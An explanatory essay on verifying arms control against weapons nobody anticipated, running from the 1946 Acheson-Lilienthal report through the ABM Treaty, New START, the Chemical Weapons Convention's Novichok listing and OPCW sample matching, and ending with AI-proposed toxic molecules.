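# Verifying arms control when the inspector does not know what to look for

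## Why an inspector needs to know what a weapon looks like

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an arms control agreement. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), one of the first studies of how to do this for nuclear weapons, objected that inspectors have no sensible way to search for any factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard". Inspectors compare what they find with what they expect a violation to look like, and they cannot do this if nobody on their side has thought of the weapon or the way of making it.

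*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was meant to give the United States a position to take at the United Nations' new commission on atomic energy. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, and the committee recruited five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority and chaired the group; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three executives from Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. They toured the wartime plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and finished the report in under eight weeks.

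### The objection of 1946

Like most people at the time, the consultants began with the idea of banning atomic bombs and having an international inspectorate enforce the ban. They unanimously rejected this scheme, partly because producing atomic energy for power involves many of the same steps as producing it for bombs (the modern term is dual-use). Finding a uranium processing plant therefore would not by itself prove a violation. Control would have to cover every stage on every path from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own.

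The paths would also change. Barnard and colleagues expected an agency that only inspects to be slow to notice new science, and they pointed out that an operator intent on evasion would hide the discovery that made evasion possible. The inspectorate would therefore have to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone trying to escape it. This standard is hard to meet because an evader needs only one route that the inspectors have missed.

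They doubted that such an inspectorate could find its staff, because people good enough to spot an unfamiliar process would not want to spend their days auditing and looking for bad faith. By one estimate they cited, guarding a single gaseous-diffusion plant (a factory that concentrates the explosive form of uranium) against diversion would take 300 inspectors.

The sentence about the factory supports only a limited conclusion. The consultants ranked the human and political difficulties above the technical ones, and their main argument was that rival nations, each free to develop atomic energy, would suspect one another whatever the inspectors reported. They opposed inspection only as the sole safeguard, and called it a vital component of any wider system. They were also predicting without experience to draw on, because no international nuclear inspectorate had yet existed. A later section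 covers their own remedy, international control of uranium by an agency that does its own research.

### How inspection works

Inspection systems under later treaties usually start with a declaration, in which a state describes its relevant sites, materials and activities. Inspectors then visit, and they may leave sensors in place between visits. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes routine inspections, which examine declared sites periodically and imply no suspicion, from challenge inspections, which a state or the treaty's inspectorate can request at very short notice. States also watch from outside with what treaties call national technical means: satellites, aircraft, radar, seismic stations and the interception of signals. These do not need the watched state's cooperation, but their distance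 from the target limits what they can show.

To use these observations as evidence, an analyst has to compare them with a signature, the observable trace that a given activity leaves. For example, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1974 to cap the size of underground nuclear tests, and one way of checking the cap was to record how fast the shock wave travelled through the surrounding rock. As Tulliu and Schmalberger describe it, analysts estimated the yield by comparing the recordings with mathematical models built on data from earlier experiments. Without those experiments, analysts would have had no models and could not have estimated the yield from the recordings.

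The governments that signed an arms agreement make the final judgement on compliance, even where an international body has collected and analysed the data. No agreement can be verified with complete certainty, and states have never agreed how much certainty is enough. A strict standard requires verification to catch any violation in good time, while a looser one requires this only for violations large enough to be threatening. The looser standard is easier to meet, but someone has to know how large a threatening violation is. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, has a working figure for plutonium. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) sets the "significant quantity", the amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, at 8 kilograms. Nobody could give such a figure for a weapon that has not been thought of.

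### Correctness, completeness and two kinds of mistake

Suppose a state declares a store of 100 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. The declaration is correct if the containers hold what the state reports, and complete only if the state has no second store somewhere else. Work in a second store would be undeclared activity, which is treaty-relevant work that the state has not reported. Inspectors can test correctness by going to a known building and weighing a known material. To test completeness, they may have to consider a whole country and look for something that nobody has described to them.

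Inspectors can judge even correctness only in terms of probability. At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, the records never match the measured stock exactly, because every measurement carries some error, so inspectors ask whether error alone could explain the gap. If the gap at a plant where nothing has been removed has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, and inspectors raise the alarm whenever it exceeds three standard deviations, or 6 kilograms, about 0.3 per cent of checks there will produce a false alarm. But someone who removes 8 kilograms will escape notice about 16 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 4 kilograms cuts missed removals to roughly 2 per cent but raises false alarms to nearly 5 per cent. Better measurement reduces both error rates, but with the same instruments, reducing one increases the other.

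In 1977, an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency numerical goals for its safeguards, including the probabilities of detection and false alarm, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The group offered the goals as provisional guidelines, and the agency accepted them as such.

An inspector can work out the false-alarm rate from a description of honest behaviour alone, but working out the rate of missed violations also requires a description of the violation, such as that plutonium is what goes missing, and roughly how much. No one can therefore calculate the rate of missed violations for an unanticipated weapon, meaning one that the treaty's drafters or inspectors had not thought of or had ruled out. An inspectorate might try to compensate by treating every oddity as suspect, but each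 false alarm amounts to an accusation against a government, and an agency that makes many of them will lose its standing.

### Three steps that must all succeed

Detection needs three things to happen. The activity has to leave a trace; someone has to look where the trace is; and whoever looks has to recognise it. The chance of success is the product of the three:

P(detection) = P(trace) × P(look, given a trace) × P(recognise, given a look)

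With invented values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is about 0.41. One low factor is enough to make the product low. If recognition falls to 0.1, the product drops below 0.05, and if the chance of looking in the right place also falls to 0.1, it drops below 0.01.

Nuclear accountancy already works with the last two factors in one narrow setting, the checking of items drawn at random from a store. There the IAEA treats detection probability as a combination of selection probability (did the inspectors pick a container that someone has tampered with?) and identification probability (did their measurement show it?). Take the store of 100 containers again. To obtain 8 kilograms, a violator must empty four of them. If inspectors measure *n* containers out of *N*, each emptied container escapes selection with probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *D* of them escape with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*.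 Setting this equal to the tolerated risk of a miss, β, and solving gives the agency's sampling formula:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

When *D* is 4, inspectors must measure 44 containers for a 10 per cent risk of a miss, or 16 for a 50 per cent risk.

The formula assumes negligible measurement error, so inspectors detect any emptied container they select. Suppose instead that the violator has refilled the four containers with a substitute that gives the same reading as plutonium on the inspectors' instrument. The inspectors could then measure all 100 containers and still detect nothing, so taking a larger sample would not help.

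Not knowing what a weapon looks like does harm at the second and third of the three steps but has little effect on the first. A plant draws power, gives off heat and sheds particles whether or not an inspector understands how it works, although a state that knows which traces inspectors expect can choose a process that leaves fewer of them.

Inspectors cannot search a whole country evenly, so they decide where to look by working out how a state could make a weapon. For most states without nuclear weapons, the agency's analysts map "acquisition paths". On one such path, a state diverts spent reactor fuel, secretly separates plutonium from it at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared site. The analysts cover the technically plausible paths, whatever they think of the state's intentions, and these paths determine the objectives of the inspections. Inspectors therefore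 make no visits to check for a route that the analysts have never heard of or consider absurd.

Inspectors may also fail to recognize evidence of a weapon they don't know to look for. When they wipe surfaces for dust, laboratories screen the samples for radioactivity, elements such as uranium and plutonium, and the by-products of nuclear reactions. This screening is very sensitive to what it was designed to find, but it could miss dust from a weapon process that involved none of those substances.

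Inspectors can, however, notice a locked door or a broken seal without knowing what a weapon looks like. The agency does pursue such anomalies, which it defines as unusual observable conditions that might result from diversion or misuse, or other problems that keep it from reaching a conclusion. The glossary's examples include refused access, unreported changes to a plant's design, a significant difference in the inventory, and tampering with cameras or seals. Nearly all are departures from something the state had declared or agreed to. Looking for anomalies works well where there is an agreed picture of normal activity at a site, and much less well at undeclared sites, where no such picture exists. The 1946 sentence is therefore too strong as a claim about declared sites, but close to right about undeclared ones.

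### Four cases of the unforeseen

"Unforeseen" covers several situations, and they leave inspectors with different amounts to go on.

A state may build a known weapon by an unexpected route. Iraq took such a route in the 1980s when it set out to enrich uranium with calutrons, electromagnetic machines that most outside experts considered obsolete. In such cases, inspectors know the weapon and the material it needs, but not what the plant looks like. With some foresight, they can prepare for these routes. Since 1999 the IAEA has had a scheme for monitoring separated neptunium and americium, two elements outside the usual uranium and plutonium routes, so that it can warn its governing board if the quantities become large enough to matter.

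A state may also develop a new agent of a known class. Soviet chemists did this with the Novichok nerve agents, which the original lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not name. Such an agent has a familiar purpose and effect on the body, but inspectors can miss it if their lists or instruments cover only particular molecules.

A weapon can also be so new that no treaty names it, as the atomic bomb was in 1945. Governments had drawn up their plans for the United Nations at San Francisco only weeks before the first test, and Barnard and colleagues noted that those plans now needed a specific control added. The problem here starts before detection, because inspectors have no mandate to look for a weapon that no rule covers, and a state that builds one may be breaking no promise.

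An AI system may have capabilities that its developers did not expect. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, could write short computer programs, although the company had not specifically trained it to.

This last case is why advanced AI raises the old question again. Developers of a large language model choose the training data, the size of the model and the amount of computing. Training then adjusts billions of numerical parameters so that the model predicts text better. No one writes down a list of abilities during this process. Developers can often forecast how far the average prediction error will fall as they add computing power, but it is harder to foresee which particular tasks the improved model will be able to do. They often find out by testing the model after training, and users sometimes discover more after its release.

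Declarations rest on the assumption that the party making them knows what it has. Iraq's engineers knew about the calutrons and Soviet chemists knew about their nerve agents, so both countries could have made complete declarations and chose not to. An AI developer can declare everything it knows in good faith and still leave out the ability that matters most. The IAEA counts on the threat of discovery to deter states from cheating, but that threat cannot deter someone who does not know there is anything to discover. Inspectors also cannot learn of the ability by reading the company's files or questioning its staff, because the information is not there until somebody runs the right test.

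## How treaties word bans on weapons not yet invented

Inspectors take their mandate from a treaty's wording, and its drafters have to guess what weapons will be invented later. Some drafters have named the weapons they knew. Others have banned anything that serves a forbidden purpose, or have committed the parties to discuss new weapons when they appear.

### Naming weapons: Versailles and the rocket

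The Treaty of Versailles, imposed on Germany in 1919, is the usual example of a list of banned weapons that left one out. It forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines, poison gas or an air force, and limited how many guns of each calibre it could have. It did not mention rockets, which few soldiers at the time took seriously. By the end of 1932 the German army's ordnance office was paying the engineer Wernher von Braun to develop liquid-fuel rockets. This work led to the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp in the last year of the Second World War. Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the programme, later gave the treaty's limits as one reason for the army's interest.

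The omission of rockets from the Treaty of Versailles explains less than this story suggests. In the 1920s the German army was already breaking the treaty's explicit bans by training tank crews and pilots and testing poison gas at secret sites in the Soviet Union, so a ban on rockets would be unlikely to have stopped it. The treaty also arguably covered rockets without naming them. Article 168 allowed Germany to make "arms, munitions, or any war material" only in factories that the Allies had approved, and that phrase could be read to include a military rocket built in secret.

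Nobody was checking by then, because the Allied control commission had left Germany in early 1927. Hitler repudiated the military clauses in 1935, seven years before a V-2 first flew successfully. The limits on heavy guns probably made a long-range weapon outside the gun tables more attractive to artillery officers, and the omission of rockets made the work easier to defend, but the omission explains little more than that.

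A list of banned weapons tells an inspector what to look for. Tanks and submarines, for example, are easy to recognize and count. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles also extended its ban on tanks to "all similar constructions suitable for use in war". Such wording covers improved versions of a known weapon, but it would not cover a weapon that works in a different way.

### Banning by purpose

A general-purpose ban prohibits agents according to their intended use, so it covers agents nobody has invented yet. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are both based on such a ban.

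Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article names no organism, and it covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production. If a laboratory assembles a new virus from synthetic DNA without a peaceful reason for holding it, the laboratory's government is immediately in breach. A second paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

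Article II of the chemical convention achieves the same result with a definition. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" and held in types and quantities that fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The Novichok nerve agents fell under this definition as soon as the convention came into force in 1997, although they were on none of its lists until states amended the lists in 2019.

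The chlorine example also shows why a purpose test gives an inspector no object to search for. An inspector can sample a cylinder and establish that it holds chlorine, but the molecule is the same whether it is meant for a weapon or a permitted use. The breach lies in the intended use, which the inspector can only infer from circumstances such as a line for filling munitions, an army as the customer, or a quantity too large for the stated use.

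The drafters used the phrase about types and quantities to try to make the test measurable. The phrase works fairly well for a nerve agent with no civilian use, since a defence laboratory may need a few grams to test gas masks but could not justify a tonne. It works badly for living agents because a few vials of bacteria can become a large stock within days, and the fermenters and freeze-driers needed are standard equipment in a vaccine plant. The biological convention sets no figure comparable to the 8 kilograms for plutonium.

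The drafters of the chemical convention supplemented its general ban with schedules, which are lists of named chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the convention also provides for routine and challenge inspections. Chemical inspectors spend most of their time on the scheduled chemicals, a much narrower set than the ban covers. The biological convention has no schedules and no inspectorate, and talks on a verification protocol failed in 2001.

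### Promising to consult: the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Each side verified compliance only by national technical means. The negotiators understood interceptors, launchers and radars well enough to write precise rules for them. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which accompanied the treaty, capped most large phased-array radars at a "potential" of three million. Potential is the average emitted power in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres, so a radar with a 300-square-metre antenna could emit at most 10 kilowatts on average.

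The negotiators could not write such a number for a defence that did not yet exist, such as one using lasers. Under Agreed Statement D, if anyone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, limits on them would be "subject to discussion" in the treaty's standing commission and to agreement through the amendment procedure.

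This wording held for thirteen years. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty authorised testing and developing defences using new physical concepts and banned only their deployment. The administration wanted such defences for its Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included weapons in space. Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989) recounts that the statement surprised even the Secretary of State, George Shultz. Eight days later, after protests from Congress and the NATO allies, Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but said the programme would keep to the old one.

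The dispute was over the meaning of "ABM system". Article V forbade both countries to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Article II described an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the strict reading, function defines an ABM system and the three components are only examples from 1972, so a laser in space is an ABM system and Article V forbids testing it. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended the broad reading. He argued that the components were part of the definition, so Article V did not cover a space laser and only Agreed Statement D limited it.

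Harbour finds the broad reading very weak on the text. The word "currently" would be redundant if the list were closed, and Agreed Statement D refers to ABM systems based on other principles, which makes no sense if an ABM system must by definition contain 1972 components. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) gives the best argument for the broad reading, which is that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if the treaty's articles already covered future systems. But the statement's opening words give its aim as ensuring fulfilment of an existing obligation, so some overlap with the articles is to be expected.

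Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and was now advising Reagan, was less sure than either camp. The day after the broadcast, he called the legal position ambiguous in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. He wrote that the United States had pressed for strict controls on futuristic systems in 1972, and that the Soviet Union had resisted and agreed only reluctantly to limit deployment. The United States was now arguing for a looser rule because it now had the new technology.

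Both camps agreed that laboratory research was legal and that deployment was not. They disagreed about testing, which is the first stage that a satellite or a tracking ship has much chance of seeing. A state could have clearly observed a laser test in orbit and still not have known whether it was a violation. The wording also left lawyers room to interpret it differently. In papers published by the State Department, officials discussed whether a launcher counted as new technology because it carried a new kind of sensor, and some suggested "an interpretation broader than the broad interpretation".

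Fifteen years after the signing, Nitze and John Rhinelander, another of the negotiators, agreed that the quarrel had missed the real issue, which was what counts as a component, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Nitze had discussed with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov a list of technologies, including lasers and particle beams, with a capability threshold for each, like the three-million figure for radars. This would have turned the promise to consult into numerical limits. However, the two sides can set such limits only when they know enough about lasers, for example, to say how powerful is too powerful, and by then the weapon is no longer unanticipated. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

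### New START and the Russian weapons of 2018

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, used a weaker form of the same method. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, notes that the treaty never defines "strategic offensive arms". The treaty instead lists the existing types of intercontinental missile, submarine missile and bomber, and defines these classes broadly enough to cover modernised replacements.

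Article V distinguished between a "new type" and a "new kind" of weapon. A "new type" was a new model of a listed class, such as a new intercontinental missile, and it counted automatically under the treaty. A "new kind" was a weapon of strategic range that met none of the treaty's definitions. A party that believed a new kind was emerging had the right to raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed the treaty's operation. According to the US analysis, this provision was included only for emphasis, since either party could already put any concern on the commission's agenda. The United States also said during the talks that it would not regard future long-range non-nuclear weapons as new kinds. If Russia disputed this for a particular weapon, the United States would have to try to resolve the matter but could deploy the weapon in the meantime.

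The two clauses were similar, but they differed more importantly in what happened if talks failed. The ABM Treaty still prohibited the new system, or at least its deployment, if talks under Agreed Statement D failed, while New START did not prohibit the new weapon if talks under Article V failed.

In March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons that tested the clause. One of them, Avangard, is a glider that a rocket carries to the edge of space and that then manoeuvres towards its target at hypersonic speed. No article mentioned gliders, but the treaty did cover the intercontinental missiles on which Russia planned to mount Avangard. Vaddi, who had served on the US delegation to the commission, argued in *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START* (2019) that the glider also met the definition of a re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that survives re-entry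 and delivers a weapon. Russia accepted in November 2019 that Avangard would count under the treaty, and showed the system to American inspectors the same month (Reif and Bugos, 2019, *Moscow Sends Warning on New START*).

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, fitted none of the treaty's definitions. In *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, Melamed and Rusten (2019) wrote that Burevestnik could in theory fly 23,000 kilometres or more, and they thought both weapons were suitable for discussion as new kinds. US officials had told the Senate in 2010 that a new kind would be a nuclear weapon of strategic range that the treaty did not otherwise cover, and both weapons met that test. But the clause required both governments to agree, and Russia's foreign ministry said that the two weapons could be included only by amending the treaty,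 in which case Russia would bring its own list of American systems.

Even after agreeing on the label, the two governments would have had to work out how to inspect the weapon. Vaddi considered what would happen if Russia mounted another of the weapons, the air-launched missile Kinzhal, on its Backfire bomber. Inspections would then have had to cover the missile, the aircraft and a set of airfields that Russia had never opened to anyone. New START's inspectors knew how to count re-entry vehicles on a missile because negotiators had written the procedure in advance, but no procedure would have existed for a new kind of weapon.

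Melamed and Rusten expected neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik to enter service before 2026, and used this to argue for extending the treaty. They were right about the timing. Carnegie India (2026) notes that Putin claimed successful tests of both in late October 2025, and Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon* quotes him in July 2026 promising that Poseidon would soon begin combat duty. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) mentions reports of technical problems and delays in some of the 2018 weapons. The treaty thus expired before the gap in its coverage had any practical effect.

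### After February 2026

New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), written in the first days after the expiry, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement (RFE/RL, *New START*). In June, NIPP (2026), a US defence-policy institute, judged that the United States was apparently still keeping within the old limits, although no treaty required it to.

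The two governments also no longer have the commission where either could formally raise a new kind of weapon. Devyatkin (2026), in *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*, proposed a successor treaty that would limit Poseidon, Burevestnik and the American hypersonic missile Dark Eagle by name, applying the method of Versailles to the unexpected weapons of the last decade. Talks on a successor had not begun by 20 October 2026, when the Kremlin called for them to start urgently. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and that Russia says it received no answer. Washington wants any new agreement to include China.

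### Reach against guidance

These cases suggest that the wider a ban is, the less its wording helps an inspector recognise a breach. New START gave its inspectors serial numbers, and it limited a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles if the bomber could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling. The Backfire, with a range of nearly 7,000, stayed outside the limits. Two people with the same data would reach the same answer, but definitions this specific did not cover a torpedo able to cross an ocean. The biological convention would cover any germ that anyone ever makes for war, but an inspector could walk through a plant that was making one and see only a vaccine factory.

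A rule that depends on an object's purpose can be disputed even when the object is large and visible. The 1972 limit on radars exempted those for tracking objects in space. When the Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, the United States could see it from orbit and called it a violation, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites. Nobody disputed the radar's size or position. Nitze admitted in the 1985 memorandum that the American case depended on reading the exemption in light of the whole treaty's intent. The Soviet government conceded the violation in 1989, after years of argument.

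Defenders of wide wording reply, with good reason, that it bans a new weapon as soon as somebody discovers it. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Although the agent was not on any schedule, Britain could immediately denounce the attack as a use of chemical weapons, without waiting for states to negotiate an amendment. Russia denied responsibility, but it could not argue that the agent's absence from the schedules made it legal.

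According to Portal Obronny, an American newspaper citing Pentagon sources described the Poseidon torpedo in 2015, three years before Putin confirmed it. American intelligence had found an unanticipated weapon early and recognised what it was, but the United States still had no treaty breach to complain of.

The reply holds only if somebody makes the discovery, and a ban on purposes does little to help inspectors make it. A government under suspicion can also claim a protective purpose, which both conventions allow. But even before any discovery, a wide ban prevents scientists who work on a forbidden agent from telling themselves that the treaty overlooked it. To keep the work secret, the state has to rely on the silence of people who may know they are helping to break the law.

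## Inspection by list: chemicals, instruments and warhead tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, working mainly from the convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents that armies have made or used, such as sarin and mustard gas, and the last ingredients needed to make some of them. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more civilian uses. According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

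States may keep small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, which the OPCW monitors down to the milligram, according to Chemistry World. Inspectors may also visit plants that make only unscheduled organic chemicals. The lists still determine what they sample for there, because the rules, reproduced in a set of OPCW slides, provide for sampling to check that undeclared scheduled chemicals are absent.

### From sample to match

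*Sampling and Analysis*, a guide from the OPCW's laboratory dating from about 2014, describes the procedure. Inspectors typically collect 250 millilitres of water, 250 grams of soil or a wipe from a surface, and split the sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one, and the inspectors analyse two on the spot and hold the other five in case outside laboratories need them. An analyst then extracts the compounds of interest from the water or soil with a solvent.

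The extract goes into a gas chromatograph, where a stream of gas carries the vaporised mixture through a long, narrow tube. Different compounds travel at different speeds, so they come out at different times. Each then enters a mass spectrometer, which usually breaks the compound's molecules into charged fragments with a beam of electrons, sorts the fragments by mass and counts them. This produces a mass spectrum, a row of peaks whose positions and heights are characteristic of the compound. The method can detect a compound at a few parts per million.

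A spectrum does not identify a compound until somebody compares it with a reference. In the last step, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Fact Sheet Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026) explains, the analyst searches a large database of known chemicals for possible matches. OPCW inspectors use the organisation's Central Analytical Database, which holds data on more than 5,000 compounds. A common way of scoring a match is

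score = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the heights of the peaks at mass *i* in the sample and in the reference. Identical spectra score 1, and spectra without a common peak score 0. Suppose a listed compound has three peaks with heights of 10, 6 and 3. A harmless relative has peaks of the same heights but shares only the tallest, because the other two lie at different masses. It scores 100/145, or about 0.69. Software that reports matches above 0.8 will pass over the relative, while software that reports matches above 0.6 will wrongly name it as the listed compound.

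The OPCW laboratory regards false positives, along with impurities from industrial processes, as the biggest challenge in this work. As a second check, analysts can use the time at which a compound leaves the chromatograph. If doubt remains, the team leader can recommend to the Director-General that at least two independent laboratories analyse the spare portions. The inspectors then report on the question they started with, which in a routine inspection is whether a particular scheduled chemical is present.

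### The restricted mode

A competitor could learn a good deal from the same sample about how a company makes its products. Some companies therefore require inspectors to run the instrument in a restricted mode, in which they cannot compare spectra with general commercial libraries. Inspectors can then use only the OPCW's own database, so they can identify only the compounds in it.

Fragments of an unlisted nerve agent would reach the instrument's detector and produce peaks, but the software would find no matching entry and report nothing. Inspectors would have sampled in the right place and picked up a trace of the agent, so the only failure would be in recognizing it, and a more sensitive instrument would not help.

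General libraries are also unlikely to contain a secret agent, but in open mode the analyst can see the unexplained peak, which restricted mode hides. An experienced chemist might notice fragments typical of nerve agents and ask for further tests.

According to the laboratory's guide, the database can lack even chemicals that are on the schedules. New entries go through a formal evaluation, most recently set out in OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024). Laboratories supply the data, outside experts validate them, and the Executive Council of 41 governments approves them. OPCW's scientific advisers have told it that it also needs data on relevant unscheduled chemicals, and according to OPCW slides on its response, the laboratory is working to obtain them.

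### Novichok and the 826 days

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The British government dates the programme to the 1970s. When the convention came into force in April 1997, a broad entry in Schedule 2 covered some closely related chemicals, but no schedule covered the agent later used in Salisbury.

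The omission was partly known. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into the reports in 2011. The board found that the published chemical structures contradicted one another, and it had no data to check any of them. It had the same problem when it reviewed the reports again in 2018. The Director-General had asked governments for information, and only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, with copies of old papers and patents.

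By then attackers had used one of the agents against Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, on 4 March 2018. The OPCW's laboratories identified it in samples from Salisbury, but Britain had already reported its structure. Another poisoning with the same chemical, in nearby Amesbury that June, killed one person. Adding the agents to Schedule 1 took more than two years.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack |
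|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose an amendment | 226 |
| 27 November 2019 | Member states adopt the changes | 633 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all member states | 646 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force | 826 |

The last 180 days were a waiting period fixed by the convention. Much of the earlier time was spent on a dispute over which chemicals to list. Russia proposed its own set, which the Executive Council rejected in February 2019. Russia then objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both went to the full conference of member states. Russia dropped one group of chemicals after the Director-General found that it did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the conference adopted the rest of the Russian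 proposal along with the Western one.

A faster procedure would have saved months, but by April 2018 the agents had been missing from the schedules for 21 years. The earlier delay came mostly from states not sharing the verified information they had. The listing disturbed little legitimate business. DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* reports that Australia's regulator found no current or past interest in making or using the newly listed chemicals in the country.

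The two proposals also differed in how widely to draw the list. For the main Novichok families, the Russian text covered seven specific molecules. The Western text described a fixed core with side chains of up to ten carbon atoms at four places. Chemists can draw 879 such chains, leaving out those that contain rings. Two of the places can also hold a single hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options each, and the other two are interchangeable, which makes 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 pairs. The number of possible molecules is therefore

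880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

or about 300 billion. Most of them have probably never existed, and Russia objected that some might not be very toxic. The drafters accepted this in order to cover variants that nobody had reported.

Defining the family this broadly is more useful for legal purposes than for identifying compounds by instrument. Even if all of the roughly 5,000 compounds in the OPCW's database had belonged to this family, the database would have held one reference for every 60 million molecules in the family. A chemist who has worked out an unknown compound's structure can check whether it belongs to the family, but in restricted mode the software would still need an entry for that particular compound.

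The wide definition did not cover the next case either. On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules and combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete", though he still considers the schedules useful for verification.

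In both cases the laboratories identified an unlisted agent because somebody had already been poisoned. Navalny's doctors in Berlin found that something had blocked the enzyme that nerve agents attack, and announced this before any laboratory had publicly named the substance. This kind of test detects any agent that blocks the enzyme, whatever its structure. But it requires a victim, and it would miss a poison that worked in another way.

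### Molecules proposed by software

The list now has to cover new molecules proposed by software as well as those developed in secret laboratories. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported reversing one objective of a commercial drug-discovery model, which normally penalised candidates it predicted to be toxic. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed about 40,000 molecules above their chosen threshold in less than six hours. Some were known warfare agents, and others were new structures with predicted toxicity as high or higher.

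The team worked only on a computer. They made none of the molecules and tested none for toxicity, and predictions become less reliable the more a molecule differs from those the model learned from. They also did not show that anyone could produce the new compounds in quantity, store them or spread them. It would therefore be misleading to compare the 40,000 candidates generated in six hours with the four entries added to Schedule 1 since 1997 as though each candidate were a weapon. But the result did show that a computer could help someone find candidates that are not on the list.

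The OPCW has since held a conference on AI with Morocco, in Rabat in October 2024. That meeting and earlier ones led to an expert working group (OPCW, 2025), which began work on 1 January 2025. That year the Director-General told his scientific advisers that AI was a priority, but urged them to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025).

The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accepts that AI tools can reduce the time and expertise needed to plan how to make a toxic chemical. It describes thousands of potential relatives of known agents that may be as lethal but fall outside current controls. Customers can also send instructions to automated laboratories that do the physical work, so watching who buys chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture. The group notes that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and recommends instead that the organisation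 explore using similar tools to map molecules similar to known agents and find production routes that avoid scheduled ingredients.

One of its suggestions addresses the matching problem. Models can now predict a molecule's spectrum from its structure, so a laboratory could build a reference library of spectra for millions of compounds that nobody has ever made. Other models propose a structure for an unknown spectrum. With these tools, an inspector might recognise a new relative of sarin even if nobody had measured a sample of it before.

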